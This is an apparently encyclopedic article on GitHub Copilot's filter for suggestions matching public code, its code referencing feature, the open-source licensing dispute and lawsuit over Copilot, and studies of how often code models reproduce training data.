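# GitHub Copilot's public code filter and code referencing, and the dispute over open-source licenses

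## Copilot, open-source licenses and the complaint about copying

GitHub Copilot is an AI tool that suggests code as programmers type. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary and the world's largest host of open-source software, built it with the AI company OpenAI, whose model had learned to write code from public projects on GitHub. Much of that code carries licenses that let anyone reuse it as long as the author's name and the license text stay with it. Copilot's suggestions came with neither, and users soon found that some of them reproduced existing code. GitHub responded with a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code, and later with code referencing, which shows where the matching code appears and under what license. A group of programmers sued in November 2022. In September 2026, a US federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal of one of their claims.

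### Copilot and Codex

GitHub (2021) announced Copilot on June 29, 2021 as an "AI pair programmer" that would suggest whole lines or functions. At first, only a small group of testers could use it, as an extension for the code editor VS Code. Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported that GitHub planned to sell it if the trial went well. GitHub began selling it a year later.

A programmer typed a comment or the first line of a function, the extension sent that text and some of the surrounding code to GitHub's servers, and the servers returned a suggestion to accept, edit or reject. GitHub warned on the trial's product page, *Your AI pair programmer*, that the code might not work or even make sense. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who became one of Copilot's main critics, tried it in June 2022. He writes in *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me* that he typed the opening of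 a function to calculate the nth prime number and Copilot filled in the rest. The result relied on a second function, isPrime, which did not exist, so he typed that name and Copilot wrote that function too. He rated the work as that of a talented 12-year-old.

Copilot's suggestions came from Codex, an OpenAI language model. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe the research version in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. In May 2020 they collected Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, each the online home of one software project. They removed files that looked machine-generated and trained GPT models on the remaining 159 gigabytes. Copilot ran on a separate production version. GitHub has described Copilot's training data only as "billions of lines of public code" and has refused to list the repositories.

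During training, the model receives a stretch of code and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, so that the actual next token becomes slightly more probable. Codex processed 100 billion tokens this way. To write code, the model gives each possible next token a probability, the software picks one of the likely ones and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This process uses no stored collection of files. GitHub says the models "do not contain a database of code", a statement OpenAI (2025) quotes in a court brief.

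The model can still reproduce existing code. If a passage occurs many times in the training data, or if the programmer's text closely follows the opening of a particular file, the most likely next tokens may be the original ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that Codex sometimes, though rarely, produced code identical to its training data, and attributed this to "predictive weightings" rather than "retention and copying of specific code". That may be a fair description of the mechanism, but it doesn't settle whether the code was copied, because someone who writes out a poem from memory has also copied it.

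### What an open-source license permits

A programmer who writes code normally owns the copyright in it, even after posting it publicly, so other people need permission to copy it. An open-source license gives anyone permission to use, change and share the code under certain conditions. As the lawyer Michael Weinberg (2022) points out, public code is not necessarily open source. GitHub's public repositories also hold code with no license or with one that is not open source, and Copilot was trained on public repositories generally.

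Attribution is one of the most common conditions. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, the Ninth Circuit's opinion in the programmers' lawsuit, Judge Miller (2026) explains it as a duty to include the license, with the author's name and copyright notice, in any copy or derivative of the code. The MIT license requires almost nothing else. A company may use MIT-licensed code in a commercial product and keep the product's source secret, as long as the copyright notice and license text appear in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software".

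The GNU General Public License (GPL) also requires the notice, and anyone who distributes a program derived from GPL code must release that program, including its source code, under the GPL too. Supporters call this copyleft because it uses copyright to keep software open. Butterick, who publishes his own work under the MIT license, cannot include GPL code in it because he would be granting permissions he never had.

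Much of the early argument about Copilot concerned the GPL, the license under which a company has the most to lose. The programmer david.a.wheeler (2021) thought this focus was misguided. He wrote in *It's not just the GPL or protective licenses* that practically all open-source licenses require attribution, and that Copilot was not meeting those requirements either. The lawsuit made the same argument. In *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot*, Butterick (2022) lists 11 popular licenses as the basis for the suit, including the MIT license and the GPL, all of which require attribution.

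An attribution condition keeps certain details attached to a work, which US law calls copyright management information (CMI). CMI is conveyed with the work and identifies it, through details such as its title, author, copyright owner and terms of use. OpenAI gives the example of a book's copyright page; in software the equivalent is usually a comment at the top of a file or a license file beside it. Section 1202(b) of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids anyone to intentionally remove or alter CMI without authority, or to distribute CMI or copies of a work knowing that someone has removed or altered the CMI without authority. The person must also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that the act will enable or conceal copyright infringement.

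### The critics' case and the companies' reply

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free software and copyleft, privately put questions to GitHub in the summer of 2021. When GitHub did not answer, it published its objections in the essay *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?* (Kühn, 2022). Butterick's essay followed in June, just after Copilot went on sale.

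Their licensing argument starts with an author who allows copying on condition that the notice stays with each copy. OpenAI trains Codex on the author's file, among millions of others. GitHub hardly disputed this step, having said that the text of the GPL appeared more than 700,000 times during training, which Kühn took as effectively confirming that the training set included copyleft code. Copilot then offers another programmer a passage that reproduces the author's code without the notice. If the programmer accepts it and ships it in a product, that copy violates the author's condition, and if the code was under the GPL, the whole product may be under the wrong license. Kühn (2026) explains in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* that the GPL's permission also ends automatically when someone violates its terms.

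A careful user could do little about this. GitHub advised people to treat Copilot's output like any code they had not written themselves and to take precautions such as "IP scanning", a check for other people's intellectual property. Butterick replied that Copilot "completely severs the connection" between the licensed code that goes in and the code that comes out, so users lacked the information needed for such a check. Kühn thought they could rely only on luck and educated guesses. Both men advised against using the tool. Butterick also predicted that software companies would ban it, but later conceded in a note added to his essay that this did not happen.

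Weinberg was less alarmed. He saw Copilot as a replacement for searching Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and the snippets people copy from it are rarely properly licensed either. He thought that expecting license-cleared code from Copilot every time held it to a higher standard than ordinary practice. This is a reasonable point about programmers' habits, but someone who copies from a web page can at least see which page it was.

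GitHub's first public answer came from Nat Friedman, its chief executive at the time. Posting on the forum Hacker News as natfriedman, he wrote that training on public data is fair use and that the output belongs to the operator, "just like with a compiler". A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run. Another user, tlamponi, objected that the comparison supports the opposite conclusion, because someone who compiles the Linux kernel, which is under the GPL, gets a program that is still under the GPL.

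GitHub and Microsoft's *Response Brief for Defendants-Appellees GitHub, Inc. and Microsoft Corporation* (2025) compares open-source code to a public library. The companies argue that the whole point of open source is that anyone may learn from it and build on it, that a language model may therefore do the same, and that what the model generates is "brand new". OpenAI likens Codex to a student who reads examples of code in order to write his own. In a launch FAQ that OSnews quoted, GitHub had similarly called Copilot "a code synthesizer, not a search engine" and said that the vast majority of its suggestions had never been seen before.

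This reply is more convincing about training than about output. Someone who publishes code under the MIT license has little ground to complain when others study it. But the same license attaches a condition to copying, and the critics are complaining about the suggestions that reproduce someone's code. Calling those suggestions new assumes the point in dispute. Most suggestions are original, but that does not answer the complaint either, because a license applies to each copy separately.

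In *Give Up GitHub*, Kühn and Gingerich (2022) also asked why Microsoft left the source code of Windows and Office out of the training set if a company may train on any code without any obligation under its license. GitHub refused to answer. Its silence looked bad, though a company can have reasons unrelated to licensing for keeping secret code out of a public product.

### Why the argument turns on copyright

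Both sides largely agree that an open-source license works by giving permission, so its conditions generally bind only people who need permission. OpenAI says in a footnote that the licenses in the lawsuit do not purport to restrict anything that copyright law does not already restrict. As a defendant, OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the wording of the GPL supports it. In a passage that Kühn quotes, version 3 of the license refers to copying or adapting a work "in a fashion requiring copyright permission". Kühn also describes strong copyleft as reaching everything that copyright governs, which implies that it reaches no further.

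Deciding whether a suggestion breaks a license first requires knowing whether it is a copy or a derivative of a protected work. According to a 2021 post on TechnoLlama, a technology law blog, Copilot's suggestions were unlikely to meet that test often. Infringement requires substantial reproduction, and very common code may just be the usual way of doing something, in which case it may not come from the training data. Butterick's isPrime function illustrates this. It tries each smaller number as a divisor, as countless beginners' programs do, so a match with any one of them would be weak evidence of where it came from. A long function that repeats one author's comments and odd choices is much better evidence of copying. Cases in between are harder, such as a distinctive function with its variables renamed, which is no longer the same text but may still be a derivative work.

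Even a clear copy may be lawful under fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Weinberg explains that if a copy is fair use, the copier needs no permission and can ignore the license's conditions, including attribution. Friedman wrote as if the matter were settled, and Kühn called that claim risible. The nearest precedent Kühn could find was *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan whole books so that people could search them. Copilot writes code rather than finding it, and Kühn argued that the true equivalent for software would be a tool that points developers to the right repository, where they could read the license and comply with it.

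Weinberg thought the law did not clearly favor either side, and it has stayed contested. According to Mass Law Blog, the federal judge Vince Chhabria has since written that training AI models on protected works without permission will be illegal in most cases, although the AI developer before him won on the evidence. A ruling on training might not settle the question about Copilot's suggestions, because, as Butterick pointed out, the input to an AI system could qualify as fair use while its output did not.

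GitHub's terms of service may also give the company permission to use whatever people upload, regardless of the code's license, an argument Weinberg credits to Franklin Graves. That permission could protect GitHub, but it is less clear that it would protect a customer who ships someone else's function without the notice.

GitHub could not tell its customers how courts would rule on these questions, but software can check whether a suggestion has the same text as a file on GitHub. A match does not prove infringement, since the code may be commonplace or the use fair, and a text comparison can miss a reworded copy. Without such a check, though, the user does not know that there is an author to credit, and the author never learns of the copy. Butterick had asked for a Copilot that let users see the source and license of each part of the generated code. Kühn and Gingerich noted early reports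 that Amazon's rival tool CodeWhisperer, launched in the same month, was trying to supply attribution and license details with its suggestions. GitHub's filter and its code referencing feature both start by comparing text, but they differ in what they do with a matching suggestion.

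## How the filter and code referencing work

GitHub's "Suggestions matching public code" setting controls both features. The user, or the user's employer, sets it to Block or Allow. Block turns on the public code filter, and Allow lets matching suggestions through with code references. Microsoft calls the filter "duplicate detection" in its contracts.

### The path of a suggestion

Ryan Salva, GitHub's vice president of product, explains in *How GitHub Copilot handles data* that Copilot builds a prompt from the open file, related files and details such as file paths. The prompt goes to a proxy, a server between the editor and the language model. Software on the proxy screens the prompt for toxic language, questions unrelated to programming and attempts to trick the model, then passes it on. The model's response returns through the proxy, where the software checks it for obvious bugs and common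 security holes and cuts it off if it contains email addresses, login credentials or similar identifiers. The software also compares the response with public code if the customer has chosen that option.

The filter therefore works only on what the model has already written. It does not change the training data or stop the model from generating someone else's function.

Before comparing code, the software removes all spaces, tabs and line breaks, so code that someone has only re-indented still matches. It then looks up the remaining text in an index, which saves it from reading every file on GitHub. In 2023, GitHub said the index covered "billions of files" and the check was allowed 10 to 20 milliseconds. The check has to be fast because Copilot makes suggestions while people type, which probably leaves little time for anything more elaborate than comparing text.

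GitHub has described the length requirement in two ways. Salva writes of suggestions over about 150 characters, which implies that the suggestion alone must be that long. In its current documentation, GitHub says that the software compares suggestions together with "the surrounding code of about 150 characters". If the 150 characters are the total for both, code already in the file counts toward the length, so a shorter suggestion could still meet the requirement.

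Here is an invented example. A programmer is writing a Python function that turns a date into one of eight phases of the moon, and has typed four lines:

```
def moon_phase(year, month, day):
    days = days_since_epoch(year, month, day)
    cycle = (days - 5.597661) / 29.5305882
    fraction = cycle - floor(cycle)
```

Copilot then generates the last line:

```
    return round(fraction * 8) % 8
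```

Suppose a public repository contains the same five lines. Without whitespace, the suggestion has 25 characters, far too few to match by itself. The programmer's four lines bring the total to 151, which is enough for a match. If the setting is Block, Copilot doesn't show the last line. If it is Allow, Copilot shows the line and can point to the repository, although the programmer typed five-sixths of the matching text.

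Surrounding code can also prevent a match. If the programmer had written the first four lines differently, the same 25 characters would have gone through without a reference, no matter how many public files contain them. GitHub says Block also hides "a near match" but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether a change as small as renaming one variable would be enough to prevent a match.

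### What the programmer sees

When the filter finds a match in Block mode, Copilot discards the suggestion and moves on to the next one in the queue. In chat, the user may get an explanation instead. *Introducing Code Referencing for GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio* (Patel, 2024) shows the old message that users saw when Copilot blocked a response that matched public code.

In Allow mode, an inline suggestion (one that appears in the file as the programmer types) that matches public code looks like any other. Once the programmer accepts it, Copilot logs the match. One of GitHub's sample log entries is for FizzBuzz, a beginners' programming exercise. The entry records where the programmer accepted the code and lists two public files that contain similar code, one labeled GPL-3.0 and the other NOASSERTION, which means that GitHub found no license.

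Programmers have to open a log to see these entries. In JetBrains editors, they search the editor's general log file for "Public Code References". In VS Code, they use a menu to open a separate log for references. When GitHub announced the feature, it described a more conspicuous notification in the editor. Copilot Chat comes closer to that, with a line at the end of the answer that links to the matches.

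In 2023 GitHub said one benefit of code referencing was that developers could look at where code came from before accepting it. They can do this in chat, where the reference comes with the answer, but not with inline suggestions, where the reference appears only after the code is in the file.

### From blocking to references

According to GitHub's *Preview*, a blog post from November 2022, the filter came out in June of that year, though the plaintiffs in the lawsuit say July. Customers could then either block matching code or accept it without knowing where it came from. GitHub conceded in the post that blocking "doesn't address all use cases" and promised to show developers similar code from public repositories, an idea proposed in its own 2021 research. Developers would be able to sort the results by license, commit date (when someone saved the code to the repository) and other criteria.

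GitHub's example was a line that programs commonly use to start React, a popular library for building web pages. The line appears in thousands of files under many different licenses, and someone who did not recognize it might never learn that it originally appeared in React's own repository. The line illustrates the problem well, but it is an odd example for this feature because it has only 62 characters without whitespace. Under the 150-character rule, it could produce a reference only as part of a longer match.

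A private beta followed on August 3, 2023. By late 2024, GitHub had made code referencing generally available for chat and inline suggestions, starting with VS Code. In the same announcement, it opened the check to other companies, including developers of rival coding assistants, through Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft service that screens the output of AI systems. Copilot Chat in Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger programming environment, gained references on December 5, 2024.

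### Code that the check misses

Inline references cover only suggestions that the programmer accepts and leaves unaltered. Copilot does not separately check code that people write themselves or suggestions that they later edit. If someone accepts a matching function and then renames everything in it, any record of the source was made when they accepted it.

The index also may not cover everything the models learned from, because it leaves out private repositories and everything hosted outside GitHub. Salva describes the training data as text and code from publicly available sources "including" public GitHub repositories, which implies there were other sources. If a model reproduced a function from an author's own website, the check would find no match unless someone had also put that function on GitHub.

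GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so the check can miss recent code. It can also miss code from a repository deleted before GitHub built the current index, even if a model learned from that code earlier. References sometimes lead to files that have since moved or disappeared. GitHub says matches typically occur in less than one percent of suggestions, so an empty log is normal but weak evidence that the code is original.

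### Agents, chat and the command line

The filter has a larger gap with agents, which are versions of Copilot that carry out a task over many steps, writing and running code as they go. The cloud agent, formerly called the coding agent, works on GitHub's servers and submits its changes for a person to review. In its notice *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (February 18, 2026), GitHub said that this agent does not support Block. Even if a customer has chosen Block, matching code stays in the agent's work, and the session log highlights it with a link to the original.

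GitHub's *Application card* for its agents also warns that Copilot CLI and Spark may produce matching code even when the filter is set to Block. Programmers use Copilot CLI by typing in a terminal, while Spark builds whole web applications from a description in ordinary language.

| Product | Does Block stop matches? | Where references appear |
|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestions in editors | Yes | In a log, after acceptance |
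| Copilot Chat in editors | Yes | With the answer |
| Cloud agent | No | In the session log |
| Copilot CLI | Not always | Not on GitHub's list of products with references |
| Spark | Not always | Nowhere |

Spark is in the worst position of these. It often starts from scratch, and GitHub has found that matches are far more common in empty or nearly empty files, but Spark's users get neither reliable blocking nor a link to the source. GitHub's desktop app for directing agents runs on Copilot CLI, so it has the same limitations as the CLI's models.

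GitHub (2026) announced in August that it would merge the chats on its website and in its mobile app with the cloud agent, under a single policy, no earlier than September 28. GitHub did not mention the public code setting in the announcement. If the cloud agent's rules carry over, Block will no longer stop matches in website chat, and users will have to rely on references.

Blocking may not be on by default in the editors either. Salva describes the filter as something administrators "can optionally enable". GitHub's instructions for individual subscribers explain how to choose between Allow and Block but do not give the default for new accounts. People who use Copilot through an employer inherit the organization's setting and cannot choose their own.

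### The copyright indemnity

Businesses have a contractual reason to care about the setting. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims over the output of its AI products and, as it said when extending the promise to Azure OpenAI, to "pay for any adverse judgments". For Copilot, the promise originally depended on the filter. An earlier version of Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings*, part of its product terms, referred to the Block setting, and GitHub described the indemnity as protection for customers who had enabled duplicate detection.

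GitHub relaxed this condition when it made code referencing generally available. Copilot Business and Enterprise customers could now allow matches and keep the indemnity if they complied with the cited licenses. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* likewise requires customers either to set the filter to Block or, in "annotate mode", to follow the licenses that the references cite. A company that allows matches but never reads its logs therefore risks losing the indemnity.

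The conditions are hard to apply in some cases, such as when a reference shows only NOASSERTION and so cites no license to follow. The author normally still holds the copyright, and it is unclear whether a customer who does nothing has met Microsoft's condition.

With agents, a customer can choose Block and still receive matching code. Microsoft's condition, read literally, concerns the setting, so the customer has met it. But GitHub notes that two Copilot products support the policy only in annotate mode, and Microsoft could argue that customers using such a product must follow the licenses in its references. Spark would provide no references to follow. The published conditions do not resolve this, and a cautious company would want a written answer before relying on the indemnity for agents' work.

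Companies that buy from GitHub directly have a separate contract. According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, the old Copilot terms apply only to customers who licensed Copilot Business or Enterprise before March 5, 2026. GitHub's Generative AI Services Terms cover newer customers.

### Whether a reference satisfies a license

The indemnity protects Copilot's customers from the cost of a claim, but it does not help an author who wants credit. Whether a code reference helps that author is a separate question.

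A typical reference gives the license's short name and a web address, but not the copyright notice or license text that the MIT license requires. It appears in a log or a chat window, separate from the code, so it isn't included when a company ships the code in a product. If the license applies to that copy, the reference alone does not satisfy it.

Code referencing gives a careful programmer the means to comply with a license, which Butterick had complained was missing in 2022. With MIT-licensed code, the programmer can follow the link, find the notice and copy it into the project along with the license text. Copyleft makes GPL code harder to use this way, and a company that wants to keep its own source secret may prefer to delete the suggestion and write something else. GitHub also suggests using the published library as a dependency instead of pasting in a piece of it. The library normally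 comes with its own license file.

A programmer may not be able to tell whose code it is. GitHub has found that matching code frequently appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, often under several licenses that sometimes conflict. Suppose one repository offers a function under the GPL and another offers the same function under the MIT license. The second repository's owner may have written the function, or may have copied it from the first and attached the MIT license without the right to do so. A programmer who picks the MIT version in good faith could credit the wrong person and follow the wrong terms.

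Sorting matches by commit date, which GitHub promised in 2022, would have helped show which copy came first, but the references in GitHub's current documentation show no date for the matching code. Even a date could mislead, because people upload old code to new repositories and the original may never have been on GitHub. GitHub's 2023 post cites research that found code resembling Stack Overflow answers in up to 11 percent of Java repositories, mostly without credit. A smaller study found code from Android apps copied into Stack Overflow answers.

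GitHub says these conflicting licenses make it hard to attribute a match, and that a list of references lets developers decide "whether, what, and who to attribute". It adds that some developers want to study how others solved the problem, while others want to use the library or give credit. Leaving the decision to developers is sensible. Another study that GitHub cites found many matches in Python code too generic to trace to an original, and a tool that automatically added notices to generic code such as FizzBuzz would credit people more or less at random.

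The argument is weaker when every match leads to one repository with one clear license. Copilot could then offer to copy the notice into the project and let the programmer decline. GitHub's documentation describes no such option, so even in this case the author gets credit only if the programmer reads the reference and adds the notice by hand.

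## How often Copilot reproduces existing code

GitHub has published two very different estimates of how often Copilot's suggestions match existing code. In 2021, it counted about one "recitation", its word for a suggestion that quotes specific existing code, per user every ten weeks. By late 2022, it was saying that about 1% of suggestions contained matching code. At that rate, each of the 2021 users would have received about 11 matches a week. Much of the gap comes from differences in what GitHub counted.

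### The 2021 recitation study

Nearly 300 employees at GitHub and Microsoft used an early version of Copilot in their daily work. Albert Ziegler, a machine learning engineer at GitHub, searched the suggestions they received for quotations from the training data. He included only Python suggestions made up to May 7, 2021, which left 453,780 suggestions over 396 "user weeks". A user week is a calendar week in which one person used Copilot to write Python.

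A program first looked for overlaps with the training data. It ignored whitespace and split the code into "words", counting brackets, commas and other symbols as words. Ziegler set the minimum overlap at 60 words, or about six lines, because he thought shorter overlaps would rarely be interesting. Code that the programmer had already typed counted toward the 60, since Copilot might have written that as well.

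Only 473 suggestions passed, about one in 960. Ziegler sorted these by hand with help from other developers. Many were near repeats, which happened when a programmer typed a comment and Copilot offered almost the same code again. Removing the repeats left 185. He set aside 144 of these because they were long repetitive strings, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the usual way of doing a common task. He compared this last group to the sentence "I'm taking out the trash", which many people have said without quoting anyone. The remaining 41 had something specific in common with existing code or comments, and he counted these as recitations.

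That is one recitation per 10 user weeks (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), or about one in 11,000 suggestions. The employees would have seen quoted code more often, because Ziegler counted repeated suggestions only once. He estimated that 17% of all the hits a user would see were recitations, which comes to about 80 of the 473, or one every five user weeks. The people who sorted the cases were unsure about 34 of them, a small share of the total but nearly as many as the recitations. GitHub published the matching snippets so that others could sort them differently.

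All 41 passages appeared in at least 10 files, and 35 appeared in more than 100. Training used each file only once, so the model could memorize a passage only if many files contained it.

Most of the recitation happened near the beginning of a file. An empty file gives the model almost no specific context, so the most likely continuation is text that many other files begin with. This is why Copilot suggested the text of the GPL to one employee. In another case, a few lines of context were enough for Copilot to produce code that came almost entirely from coursework for a robotics class, which students had uploaded in several versions. As a file fills with the names and purposes of one project, the file and Copilot's suggestions stop resembling any file in the training data. GitHub later changed Copilot to require a minimum amount of code before suggesting anything, so the newer version would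 not have made some of these suggestions.

The trial covered only the company's own staff, and Ziegler warned that results might differ for people who code differently. Professional developers spend most of their time in existing files, where Copilot rarely quotes, while students and people writing small scripts often start new ones. Ziegler also had to count anyone who wrote some Python in a week as a user for that week, so full-time Python programmers may have seen more recitations. The confidence interval reflects only chance variation among these employees and doesn't account for these differences. The trial also didn't test how much existing code someone could get out of Copilot by deliberately trying to.

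In OpenAI's Codex paper, Chen and colleagues cited the study for a rate of identical output below 0.1%, so their figure isn't separate evidence. They added that the copied code consisted of common expressions or conventions that appeared "over and over again" in the training data. The recited passages did appear many times, but "common expressions or conventions" describes the 144 cases that Ziegler set aside better than the 41 he kept, which include a student's solution to a robotics assignment.

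### What the 1% figure means

In a December 2022 FAQ, GitHub attributed the 1% figure to its "latest internal research" but gave no sample size or method. The figure was the share of suggestions containing a snippet longer than about 150 characters that matched the training set. Salva has since used the same figure for matches with public code on GitHub, which differs slightly from the training set.

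| What GitHub counted | Number | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 2021: overlaps of at least 60 "words" | 473 | 0.10% |
| 2021: the same without repeats | 185 | 0.04% |
| 2021: recitations | 41 | 0.009% |
| 2022: matches of more than about 150 characters | Not published | About 1% |

Changing the threshold can raise the measured rate even if Copilot's behavior stays the same. The five-line moon-phase function is just long enough to match under the later 150-character rule, but it has only 46 words as Ziegler counts them, so he would have discarded it. Conversely, one of his examples, a dense search pattern, has 100 words in about 100 characters, so it passes his test but would be too short for the later one. Ordinary code is more like the moon-phase function, so the later rule probably catches more of it.

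Counting common idioms raises the rate too. Ziegler's count of hits, with repeats removed, fell by more than three quarters when he excluded the commonplace ones. The 1% figure apparently includes such code, because GitHub describes many of the matches in its FAQ as common or "perhaps even universal" solutions to a problem. The two figures don't establish that Copilot copied ten or a hundred times as much in 2022 as in 2021. It may have copied more, but GitHub has not published enough to tell.

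The 1% is also an average over very different situations. GitHub says it almost never sees a match when existing code surrounds the suggestion. If, for example, one suggestion in 20 came in a nearly empty file and all the matches occurred there, the rate would be 20% in those files and zero elsewhere.

The 1% figure is the share of suggestions that match something in a huge body of code, not the chance that any one author's code will appear, a distinction that later mattered in the lawsuit. Passages that appear in many files are more likely to be matched. In the 2021 trial, Ziegler found no recitation of code that appeared in fewer than ten files. When something happens zero times in a large number of independent tries, statisticians take three divided by the number of tries as a rough upper limit on its true rate. Here that limit is about one in 150,000 suggestions for all code in fewer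 than ten files combined. The chance that a given suggestion contains one particular author's function would be far smaller.

But Copilot makes a great many suggestions. According to GitHub, it had attracted more than a million developers by August 2023. If each of them received as many suggestions as the employees in the trial, a rate of one in 150,000 would mean more than 7,000 suggestions a week that reproduced rarely copied code. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be much lower. Still, an author's code may have a fair chance of eventually appearing in somebody's editor, even if it almost never appears in a given suggestion.

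### Why models repeat some passages

Researchers call it memorization when a model can reproduce part of its training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured it in GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on a public collection of books, web pages and open-source code. They gave a model the beginning of a passage from that collection and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50 tokens. Those 50 tokens average 127 characters, which is not far below Copilot's threshold.

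Larger models memorized more, with a tenfold increase in size raising the share of test passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. To check that larger models weren't simply better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times in the training data, but did so much more often when there were hundreds of copies.

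Models also reproduced more when given longer prompts. The largest, GPT-J, reproduced 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450. These percentages are high partly because the researchers deliberately chose many passages with multiple copies. They estimated that GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of its whole training set. That figure can't be compared with GitHub's 1%, which is a share of output rather than training data.

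Carlini and colleagues prompted the model with the exact text that came before each passage in the training data, which may explain why their result on prompt length seems to contradict GitHub's finding that Copilot quotes mostly in nearly empty files. A long prompt of that kind identifies one particular training file, whereas a long file that a programmer has written for a new project doesn't match any of them. The risk of copying is probably greatest when the model has almost no context or when the context is itself a copy.

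### Quake III and the sparse matrix code

In July 2021, shortly after Copilot's launch, the open-source developer Armin Ronacher was trying it out when it produced code from the 1999 video game Quake III. The code, which Wired's *GitHub’s Commercial AI Tool Was Built From Open Source Code* (2021) describes as infamous among programmers, quickly approximates one divided by the square root of a number. The game's source code is under the GPL, but Copilot added a comment with different license terms. In *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*, the programmer sircmpwn pointed out that the comment named someone who had not written the code and suggested much weaker obligations than the GPL imposes.

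Ronacher provoked this result on purpose with a prompt that included the function's well-known nickname, "fast inverse square root", and the start of its original name. Sircmpwn acknowledged that this makes it a small example, though he thought an unlucky description could have the same effect by accident. *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?* discloses that he founded a company that competes with GitHub, so he had a stake in the argument, but the copying was plain to see. The example is strong evidence that Copilot could reproduce a famous function, but it doesn't show how often Copilot did so. The false license comment may be more worrying than the copying, because a programmer who trusted it would have credited the wrong person.

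The other well-known report, from October 2022, is harder to dismiss as a trick. Tim Davis, a computer science professor at Texas A&M University, wrote on Twitter that Copilot was producing large chunks of his copyrighted code without credit or a license. The code transposes a sparse matrix, meaning it swaps the rows and columns of a table consisting mostly of zeros. Davis had published it on GitHub under the LGPL, a less restrictive license related to the GPL. According to DevClass, he typed only a comment with the words "sparse matrix transpose" in a C++ file, and Copilot's top suggestion closely resembled his code, including the comments.

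Copilot draws on a user's own files, so it might have copied the code from Davis's computer. However, another developer got similar results. Davis said he got the "same result" with "Suggestions matching public code" set to Block.

Alex Graveley, a principal engineer at GitHub who invented Copilot, answered that the code was "similar, but different" from the original. He called it a tough problem and said scalable solutions were welcome. Davis declined to comment until he heard back from GitHub and Microsoft, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *How GitHub Copilot Could Steer Microsoft Into a Copyright Storm*.

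Graveley's answer is a weak defense against the charge of copying. A programmer who copied someone's function, comments included, and changed a few details would still owe the author credit. But the answer may well explain why the filter failed, because comparing exact text misses copies that a person or model has lightly altered. Ziegler had conceded in 2021 that some suggestions with an obvious source would be hard for GitHub's tool to detect.

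A copy does not have to be exact to infringe copyright. The legal paper *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites research in which models produced near-verbatim copies of works that researchers could not extract word for word, and argues that these copies are similar enough to infringe. If so, a count of exact matches leaves out some of the cases that matter most to authors.

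### Measurements on newer models

Copilot no longer depends on the 2021 Codex model, and users can choose among models from several companies. Recent research has mostly tested models directly, without Copilot's prompts or filter, so the results indicate what existing code the models can reproduce, but not how often Copilot reproduces it.

Rates depend heavily on what researchers ask for. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) covers attempts to extract training data from StarCoder2, a family of open models for code. The easiest material to extract was license texts and "data carriers", which are files that mostly hold data. The smallest model reproduced 76% of the data carriers in the test set, but only 19% after further training on other code. Results for license texts and data carriers are weak evidence about ordinary functions. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses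 When Reusing Code* (2025) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 had a more than 50% chance of returning copyleft code when researchers asked for functions whose opening lines were in the training data. Programmers rarely make such requests by accident.

In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues tried to separate memorized code from code that any competent model would write. They compared each open model they tested before and after a later round of training. They gave both versions the first line of a function from that round's training data, along with up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and had them generate the rest. They counted the function as memorized only if the later version's output was close to the original and the earlier version's was not. They also used another model to select functions with meaningful logic,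 of the kind an author might want to protect.

By this measure, the models had memorized between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions nearly word for word. The comparison with the earlier version made a large difference. On one set of Python functions, the later version of OLMo-3-32B came close to the original text 1.6% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the earlier version. Some of the earlier version's matches were probably routine code, and some may have come from copies elsewhere in its training data. A filter that only compares text, like Copilot's, cannot distinguish these cases.

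Larger model size and repeated code were again associated with more memorization. A smaller version of OLMo-3 memorized up to 50% less. In the Python data, functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced closely had nearly five near-duplicates each on average, compared with 0.2 for functions that it did not reproduce in text or behavior. The average of nearly five is below the minimum of ten files in GitHub's study, but the researchers searched only part of the training data.

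Meeus and colleagues also ran the generated functions to see whether they behaved like the originals. OLMo-3-32B wrote some matching functions that the earlier version had failed to write, and 92% of these were worded too differently from the originals for a text comparison to flag. Companies with secret algorithms have reason to worry about this. It matters less for open-source licenses, because copyright protects how someone writes a program rather than what the program does, so many of these functions may not be copies in the legal sense.

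*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write whole programs. The researchers gave 13 recent models written specifications for 186 programs, each based on a GitHub project. The models started with an empty workspace and had no internet access, so they could not look up the original. The researchers measured how much of the models' code also appeared in the original project by comparing overlapping sequences of 12 tokens.

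Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced code that overlapped with the original by more than half in 30 of the 186 tasks, and by more than three-quarters in 13 of them. Its highest overlap was 98%. Two other Claude models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, overlapped by more than half in 25 and 24 tasks. Eight of the 13 models never did, including all three from OpenAI, whose highest overlap was 23%.

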